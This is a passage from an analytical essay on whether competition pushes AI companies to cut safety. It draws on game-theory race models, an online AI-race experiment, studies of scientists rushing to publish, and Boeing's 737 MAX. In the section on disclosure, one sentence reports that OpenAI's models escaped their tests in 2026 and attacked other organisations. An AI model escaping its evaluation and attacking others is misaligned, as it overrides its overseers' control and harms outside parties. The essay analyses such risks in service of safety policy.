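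The European Union's AI Act goes further in principle. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks can show that they meet their obligations under the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A European regulator can therefore judge a clause about rivals against rules that the company did not write, whereas California mainly holds a developer to what it wrote itself.

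The companies still influenced those rules through their voluntary frameworks, which served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Lawmakers who borrow from the newer frameworks will find fewer unconditional promises to copy than Anthropic's 2023 policy contained.

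## When does competition make cutting safety pay?

A company gains from cutting safety when a small cut gives it a good chance of beating a rival, and when holding back would not lead the rival to hold back too. Researchers have studied these conditions in formal models since at least 2013. The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and on whether companies should know more about each other. In several models, racing and restraint are both stable under a range of conditions. Within that range, a company's beliefs about its rival can determine whether it races, so an alarm or a promise might affect its choice.

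### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far rivals cut their safeguards when each responds to the others' cuts, using a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
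- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by cutting safety.

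If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all the teams choose the same s in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e, since the AI works with probability s either way and the team gains e from owning it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so the equilibrium is s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

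With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety (s = 1).

These results change with what teams know about capability. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. The leader is secure if it sets s = Δ/e, because the runner-up then gains nothing by taking the extra risk. A leader with a narrow lead must therefore choose a low safety level to keep it.

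The table gives the chance of disaster that these formulas imply when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge usually increase the danger in this model. But when skill matters little (low μ) and enmity (e) is low, teams that know all the capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if they don't. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut safety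 and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The leader's rule suggests that a false alarm could make the leader take more risk. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is really 0.8 ahead, so that it needs to run only a 20% risk. If it sees a rival's impressive launch and wrongly concludes that its lead is 0.3, it will run a 70% risk. This example goes beyond Armstrong and colleagues' model, which assumes that public knowledge is correct, but a code red based on a misjudged threat would work in the same way.

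The weakest assumption here is that there is one race and one prize. Anthropic released its chatbot after ChatGPT and still became one of OpenAI's main rivals. A company that is beaten to a launch usually loses only some users and revenue, so e should be well below 1 for most releases. It could be much higher if executives believe that the first company to reach some level of AI will dominate for good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses that case, assuming that the winner takes almost the whole prize and that a disaster would hit everyone. It concludes that racing is the only rational strategy, even if the disaster could be existential.

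### Do more competitors make it worse?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a race with more companies is more dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

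The model also has a critical market size, below which a company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In larger markets, companies race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. An executive could therefore sincerely warn that AI is dangerous and ask for regulation while continuing to race.

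Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety reverses when the number of companies passes the critical size. When there are few companies, they can use extra money or computing power for safety work as well as speed, so a government that restricted computing power could make the technology less safe.

Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, the danger appears as soon as there are two, but adding more makes the players less reckless. So the number of companies is a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows how they compete. In equilibrium, all players in the model choose the same level of risky activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable.

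Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause was that the least careful companies would set the pace if it stopped, which resembles Polborn's result. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find instead that when a company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. The commitment has to be credible, though, and Anthropic was free to revise its 2023 promise, so rivals would have been unwise to relax because of it.

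### Two companies that can slow down

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment and watch each other do it. The two economists finished the paper in September 2026, the month in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. They wanted to know when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their model has these parts:

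- **Capability, A.** Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
- **Safety threshold, X.** This is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.
- **Distance above safety, D.** This is the more advanced company's capability minus X.
- **Hazard, λ.** This is the rate at which disaster arrives. It is zero while D is zero or less, positive above that, and may rise with D. A hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.
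- **Profit.** A company with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and β how much the rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if both advance equally.
- **Discount rate, r.** This measures how much less a company values profits that come later.

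Only the more advanced company's capability affects the hazard, so a company that slows down while its rival races doesn't make anyone safer once the rival is ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies, racing and pacing. Under the racing strategy, a company always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where the companies stand. A company that is behind races to catch up. A company that is ahead may race a little further, then waits for its rival and for safety to catch up, unless never waiting is more profitable. Tied companies below the safety threshold race up to it, then advance along it together at speed g. Tied companies slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, and those far above it race.

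The effective hazard determines which strategies can last. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard is λ. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

| Effective hazard | Can both companies always race? | Can both companies pace? |
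|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two companies that both race with two that both pace. Racing raises their profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth more than pacing, and a company can secure that higher value by racing, no matter what its rival does, so pacing collapses.

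The upper cutoff concerns a leader at the safety threshold whose rival will never slow down. If the leader briefly drops to speed g, it loses (1 − g)α in growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, slowing briefly is better for the leader than always racing.

The labels "racing only" and "pacing only" simplify the results. Below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh rule out permanent pacing by companies tied at the safety threshold if strategies depend only on the companies' current positions. They need an extra condition on how heavily companies discount the future to show that endless racing is the only outcome even when companies can reward or punish past behaviour. Above the upper cutoff, they rule out both companies always racing, but a pair that starts far beyond the safety threshold may still race.

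### A worked example

Suppose α − β = 0.1, r = 0.15 and g = 0.5, where all rates are per year, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Two companies both start at the safety threshold, and each earns 1 a year.

If the companies pace together, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.05 a year with no risk of disaster, and the present value of those profits is 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If they race together, their profits grow at 0.1 a year, but each future year's profit arrives only if there has been no disaster. The hazard λ therefore works like extra discounting, and the present value is 1/(0.15 − 0.1 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

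| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | 55% |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | 70% |

Joint pacing therefore has a higher payoff than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 0.05, but companies won't necessarily start pacing at that point. In this model, 0.05 is also the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), where pacing becomes possible. Racing stops being an equilibrium at a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which depends on α itself and not just on the difference between α and β. This higher cutoff is 0.10 if α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and 0.25 if α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, although the payoffs in the table are the same in both cases.

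The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. The more a rival's progress hurts a company, the wider the range in which two companies can stay in a race that both would prefer to leave.

Racing is dangerous even when the hazard is in the low range. At a hazard of 0.04, racing is the more profitable choice, but ten years of it would bring a 33% chance of disaster. The companies accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to pace if they also cared about society's losses.

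Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because a company gains less by running ahead of safety. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, some risk of a race remains even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Patience also helps in that case, because impatient companies care less about the larger dangers that come later in a race. A company about to raise money, as OpenAI was when it hurried o1, may have particular reason to be impatient.

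With a hazard of 0.08, two companies already above the threshold would pause together only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed longer, both would race, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting. A slowdown is therefore easier to sustain before companies have moved far beyond what they can make safe.

### When both outcomes are possible

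The table shows what one company earns if each company picks a speed at the start and keeps it forever. The hazard is 0.08, which lies between the cutoffs when α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 10 | 4.3 |
| Company races | 12.5 | 7.7 |

A company earns more by racing whatever its rival does, so two companies that could never react to each other would both race and earn 7.7 each, instead of the 10 they would earn if both paced. Companies can keep pacing only because they do react. If the rival will start racing as soon as it sees the company race, the company can't earn the 12.5 from racing alone, and its choice is between 10 if both pace and 7.7 if both race.

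But the company has to expect that reaction. If it believes the rival will race no matter what, it should race too, because it would earn 7.7 by racing and only 4.3 by holding back. The rival can reason the same way, and then both race, as each expected. If each had expected the other to hold back, they would also have been right, and both would have earned more.

A leader may not lose much by slowing down to test its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small advantage slows down until a rival that never stops racing catches up, and then races again. Its payoff falls by only 1.5%, from 0.3448 to 0.3396. A leader certain its rival will never stop racing would still do better not to slow down, but one with real doubts might find the test worthwhile.

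Some executives talk as if they were in this middle range. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that each company would slow down only if the others did.

None of these models includes announcements or leaked memos, so the effect of a message has to be inferred. Between the cutoffs, a believable promise to hold back as long as a rival does could move both companies from racing to pacing. A company's declaration that it will do anything to win could do the opposite. Outside that range, a message that changes only what the companies expect of each other should have much less effect. Below the lower cutoff, for example, companies race even if they trust each other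 completely.

### Releasing early for fear of a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) apply similar reasoning to whether a company should release a product now or test it first, a decision much closer to the documented code reds. In their model, two companies have new AI products that may be unsafe, and each can release immediately or spend one period testing. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, its developer pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A company that releases first keeps more than half the market if a rival arrives later.

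The following numbers fit their set-up. Each product has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe. In each period, a company alone in the market earns 1 from a safe product and loses 11 from an unsafe one. Companies that release together split profits and costs equally. A company that releases early keeps 70% of the market when a later one enters. Testing finds every flaw, and profits in the two periods count equally.

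1. A company that releases early and alone expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2. If its rival releases too, it expects to lose only 0.1.
2. By releasing early, it gains 20 percentage points of the later market, either by getting 70% instead of 50% or by getting 50% instead of 30%. This matters only if both products are safe, which has a probability of 0.81, so it is worth 0.162.
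3. If the rival waits, early release changes the company's expected profit by −0.2 + 0.162 = −0.038, and it should wait as well.
4. If the rival releases, early release changes it by −0.1 + 0.162 = +0.062, and the company should release as well.

Both companies testing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both releasing untested products. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a "FOMO-driven race to the bottom", where FOMO stands for fear of missing out. Each company's expected profit is then 0.395, compared with 0.495 if both test.

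A company should release early if it thinks its rival is more than 38% likely to do so. A rumour that raised its estimate from 30% to 50% would change its decision, even if the rumour was false and its own product had not changed. OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT fits this pattern, although there is no evidence that the company reasoned this way.

In the same example, a rumour about a rival could change a company's decision only if an unsafe product cost between about 10.6 and 12.2. At a lower cost, both companies would release early whatever they expected of each other, and at a higher cost, both would wait. Raising the cost that companies bear for unsafe products could therefore protect against false alarms as well as real competition.

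In this model, rivalry can also delay releases. If tests are unreliable and the two products are likely to share flaws, each company would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

### Should rivals know more about each other?

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams usually take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. These results seem to conflict because they depend on different assumptions about what companies learn and what they can do with that information.

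In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and releasing it. Until its release, the model is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor danger. A company can therefore pretend to pace while racing in secret, and have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible above the upper one, however long the delay. Between the cutoffs, it is possible only if the delay is short enough.

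In the worked example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, pacing is possible with a delay of up to about one year at a hazard of 0.055, about two years at 0.06 and about eight years at 0.08. Secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because the threat of a future race then does little to deter cheating.

The most important difference between the two models is whether companies can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. A team that knows a rival is close can tell how much safety it must give up to win, and the rival has no later chance to reward restraint or punish recklessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep choosing, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. If the delay in that model is long enough, the companies lose this advantage, and between the cutoffs they race much as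 they would if they had to choose once.

Whether cutting safety pays also depends on the prize. In the one-shot race, a team can lose everything it cares about if a rival succeeds first. In the continuing race, both companies earn profits as long as there is no disaster, so each can protect its profits by cooperating. Competitors also learn different things in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are, which they can't change, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies watch capability grow and can tell from this whether a rival is keeping to the slower pace.

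Even in a continuing race, faster information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that a company learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. They also allow for the possibility that the rival is irrational and will never stop. Each company's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. There are usually three zones:

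- With low trust, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational and would rather stop.
- With medium trust, both stopping at once and both racing forever are possible.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational companies are less likely to race forever the more they trust each other.

In one of the paper's examples, danger is so high that stopping together is worth 10 and racing together only 1.2. Each company gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the companies can still agree to stop at once. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than 0.6 units, stopping first makes sense.

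Information has this uneven effect because it makes two plans more attractive. A company can stop first and count on its rival to follow, or keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped. Moderately fast news mainly encourages the second plan, and if both companies wait for proof, neither stops. Very fast news makes stopping first safe enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a similar mixed result, in which verification of AGI research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

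In the *Racing to Ruin* model, competition for customers makes companies go further before stopping, even when each sees immediately that the other has stopped. In one example where profits grow with capability, companies with fixed market shares stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If better technology also wins customers from the rival, they stop somewhere between 0.43 and 0.8.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could make pacing easier by revealing progress before release. This would help only if rivals could learn what the evaluators found. OpenAI has given outside evaluators access, but Google and Anthropic can't tell from that alone whether OpenAI is racing. The assumption that unreleased models are harmless also looks doubtful after OpenAI's models escaped from their tests in 2026 and attacked other organisations. If secret development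 is dangerous, a company has more reason to avoid it, but the public is also at risk before anyone outside can react.

Disclosure would be most useful if it showed whether a rival is keeping to a limit without showing a trailing company exactly how little safety it must sacrifice to catch up. In practice, the same test results may reveal both. The effect of disclosing them then depends partly on how people respond to being behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied that response using human players instead of assuming perfectly calculating companies.

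## Do people take more risk when they are behind?

People may take more risk when they fall behind a rival, but the main experiment on an AI race gives weaker evidence of this than the paper's title suggests. Players responded more consistently to a rival's risky choices than to their own position in the race. There is better evidence that scientists hurry, and check their work somewhat less, when they think someone else may publish first. Changing only the name of a game can also change how people play it, though the best-known experiments did not involve safety.

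### An AI race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online between June 2024 and July 2025, put them in pairs, and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 players. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Each player could then see the other's choice, position, earnings and level of risk.

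Every round also paid a small amount, which depended on both choices:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

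A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. Tied players faced the same risk as winners, but losers faced none.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds.

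| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Safe each earned 9 × 1 + 50 = 59. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe rival collected 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 but had only a 40% chance of keeping it. That player therefore earned 48.6 on average, less than the 59 from staying Safe. If both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect 27.2, much more than the 5.4 for staying Safe against an Unsafe rival.

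Choosing Unsafe for just one round was far more tempting. Against an always-Safe rival, a player who did this collected 8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 without a setback, and the risk of a setback was only 60%/9, or 6.7%. The average was therefore about 103, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. The rival finished half a step behind and earned 8.6.

By the same arithmetic, a player half a step behind also had a strong reason to choose Unsafe, because drawing level was worth half the prize. A player could therefore match a rival's risk out of calculation, without any particular fear of losing.

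### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting data, which stops researchers from adjusting a prediction to fit the results. They wrongly expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also wrongly expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict that player's choices in the race.

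From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. This is surprising because expected earnings if both players were reckless fell from 27.2 to 6.8. A single Unsafe round was about as tempting in both groups, but that doesn't explain why players chose Unsafe more than half the time. They may have thought more about winning the prize than about the risk of losing it.

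The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference from the other two groups was statistically significant. However, the groups played in different months, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference was not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and accounted for people playing in pairs.

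After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Such exploratory findings need more caution, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In the fullest model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice (coefficient 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. This estimate applies to players in an average position who had just chosen Safe themselves.

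The evidence about position is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048; the usual cutoff is 0.05). It was not significant (p = 0.113) in a second full model that differed only by leaving out players' first-round choices.

The estimated effect also reversed after a player chose Unsafe. If the rival had chosen Safe in that round, each step of lead raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe again by about 19%. So even if the estimates are right, players who were behind did not take more risk in every situation. The effect of position is also hard to separate from players' own willingness to take risks, because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, and the leaders must have included many who were inclined to choose it anyway.

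The registered plan included a different statistical model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking. In that model, a rival's Unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by only about a third, and neither the rival's choice (p = 0.057) nor position (p = 0.064) was statistically significant. In some pairs, both players may have taken many risks throughout, and a model without separate baselines can make this look like a response to the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating their estimates as the causal effect of one round's choice on the next.

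The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that people match a rival's risks and weak evidence that being behind makes them reckless. It can't show whether competition or race talk reduced safety, because every player had a rival and read the same words about "technological supremacy".

Earlier experiments on contests make it more plausible that competitors' positions affect how much risk they take. Fernández Domingos and Han note in their review of this work that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. The effect also varies with the rules, people's standing and whether they won or lost before. The most worrying case would be a developer that is far behind in what it sees as a winner-take-all race. These experiments give less reason to expect a gamble in an ordinary product launch, where the loser keeps most of its customers.

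### Can the result apply to companies?

The players were strangers competing for a few pounds. Their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game, and nobody else could object to them. An AI company has more to lose from recklessness, including its reputation, and it employs people whose job is to notice danger. It also has far more to gain from winning. Some of these differences discourage risk and others encourage it, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a company.

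The game differs most from AI development in its rules about setbacks. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Unsafe. A second player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind throughout and collects 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 with no risk. The winner collects 118.4 but has only a 10% chance of keeping it, so its expected payoff is 11.8, less than the second player's. In a real race to build dangerous AI, a company that deliberately finished second would still suffer from the winner's catastrophe.

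Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations of players who copy successful strategies. When success strongly influenced which strategies spread, always being reckless did best at a maximum risk of 10%, and starting with Safe before copying the rival did best at 90%. But the simulation fitted the real players best when success had very little influence. It is therefore a weak explanation of their behaviour, although it shows how copying could keep a race going.

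The tendency to match a rival is probably the finding most likely to carry over to AI companies. They can watch each other's launches, and some of their safety rules already allow them to take a competitor's weaker safeguards into account. This can happen even when a company isn't behind, as long as it notices or believes that a rival has taken a risk and gained from it.

### When someone else may get there first

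Isolating the effect of competition requires comparing people who have a rival with people who don't. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared these groups in a game where players tried to guess a hidden fact and could guess early or gather more information first. Some players earned a reward for every correct guess, while others risked losing out to a competitor who guessed before them. Players with a competitor gathered less information before guessing and were less accurate.

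In another part of the experiment, players had to solve arithmetic problems to get each piece of information. The researchers found no evidence that competition made players solve the problems faster, as it would have if they had worked harder. At least in the game, competition clearly led people to stop checking sooner, while any effect on effort was too small or uncertain to detect. This is relevant to the claim that an emergency can speed up a launch through effort and focus alone.

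Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found a similar pattern among structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public database. The database is well suited to this kind of research because it includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how much detail it captures, and lets researchers identify teams that worked on the same protein at the same time.

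The two economists estimated how promising each protein had looked, based on characteristics that scientists would have known before starting work. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this scale with proteins at the 10th. Teams working on the more promising proteins were 4 percentage points more likely to be racing another team. They finished more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse, which is a large difference.

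How hard a protein is to study doesn't seem to fully explain why quality fell as proteins became more promising. Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity, which made little difference. Government-funded groups whose mission was to map many kinds of protein, and who cared less about publishing first, also showed a less steep fall in quality. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen as steeply in those groups as in others.

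Losing one of these races is rarely disastrous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. Scientists still hurry, and the quality of their work suffers, even though the rewards are far less lopsided than in the AI experiment, where the winner took all 100 units.

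The economists then ran a survey experiment that nearly isolates the effect of believing that a rival exists. They asked scientists to imagine having preliminary results for a project. Half read that they were fairly confident nobody else was working on something very similar, with less than a 10% chance of a competitor. The other half read that the chance was above 90%. The survey's registry entry, *Competition and Quality in Science* (2023), is dated the day before the survey was due to start.

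Among 309 structural biologists, those who imagined no competitor said they would take 17 months to finish, and those who imagined one said 11. Imagining a competitor lowered their score on a list of six quality checks by only 3.4%, but by 5% to 10% for the most demanding checks, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones. Hill and Stein also received answers from 8,237 researchers across several sciences. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and lowered the quality score in nearly all of them.

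So a belief about a rival can cut the planned time by a third while people report dropping few of their checks. An AI company could likewise launch much earlier and still run every test on its list. But people may understate how many checks they would skip, and a scientist who still does a "thorough" review may do it faster. Roughly one in ten of the invited structural biologists completed the survey, and those who did may be unusually careful or unusually worried about competition.

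The survey also compared being nearly certain of having a rival with being nearly certain of having none. AI companies already know they have strong rivals, so a code red changes their beliefs by much less. It may persuade staff that a competitor is closer than they thought, but the effect should be smaller than the survey's six months out of 17.

Mistakes are easier to repair in structural biology than in some parts of AI. Other teams later improved many of the rushed structures and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, although the repeated work cost somewhere between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion over five decades. An AI company can also correct a model that flatters its users, but it can't take back help that a model has already given to someone building a weapon.

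### Boeing's answer to Airbus

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case in which a company changed its plans because of a rival and the resulting product killed people. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that were expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. The following month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He thought it would probably design a new small aircraft instead.

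That spring, the head of American Airlines reportedly told Boeing's chief executive by phone that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. Boeing dropped the idea of a new design, and in August it announced the MAX, a 737 with new engines. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes these events under the heading "Competitive Pressure".

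The new, larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down, using data from only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Faulty data triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. During development, a Boeing engineer raised concerns about relying on a single sensor, but the company did not adequately address them.

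The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the need to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to make extensive efforts to cut costs and protect the schedule during development. Senior managers installed a countdown clock to remind staff of the schedule, according to Good Morning America. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots, which gave it a reason to play down how much the new software changed the aircraft.

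AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes that conclusion. It argues that the committee relied too heavily on the general press and made many errors, and it singles out the finding about pressure from Airbus. The objection is somewhat persuasive about the telephone call, which the committee took from The New York Times, but less so about the order of events, because the companies' own announcements give the dates of the Airbus launch, American's order and Boeing's reversal.

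Competition may still explain less than this sequence suggests. Airbus had also put new engines on an older design, so that choice did not by itself make the MAX dangerous. Boeing had other reasons to want a cheap, profitable aircraft. By early 2015 it had already lost more than $26 billion producing the 787, and an analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. The committee also blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

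For AI companies, the most useful part of the case is how early Airbus influenced Boeing's decisions. Boeing changed its plans in 2011, and the FAA approved the aircraft in 2017. Boeing had more than five years for development, whereas OpenAI squeezed its GPT-4o tests into a week. Pressure from Airbus shaped the design and the budget, and engineers then had to make that design safe. An AI company could similarly respond to a rival by choosing a riskier way to train its next model, and comparing testing times would not reveal that choice.

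A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had broken no regulations. So following the rules did not guarantee safety, even in an industry where a regulator has to approve the product. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. But they can change a model within days, while Boeing had hundreds of aircraft in service. The MAX is also famous because it crashed, and one disaster is little evidence of how often companies respond to a rival without harming anyone.

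### When only the name changes

Boeing faced a real loss of business, and the scientists in Hill and Stein's survey imagined a competitor. A code red may also affect people through its name alone. In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) tested how much a name affects play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by betraying the other player, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray.

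The players were students at Stanford University. The researchers told half of them that they were playing the "Wall Street Game" and the other half that they were playing the "Community Game". The rules and payoffs were identical. The researchers then repeated the experiment in Hebrew with Israeli pilots, again using one name that suggested financial competition and one that suggested community.

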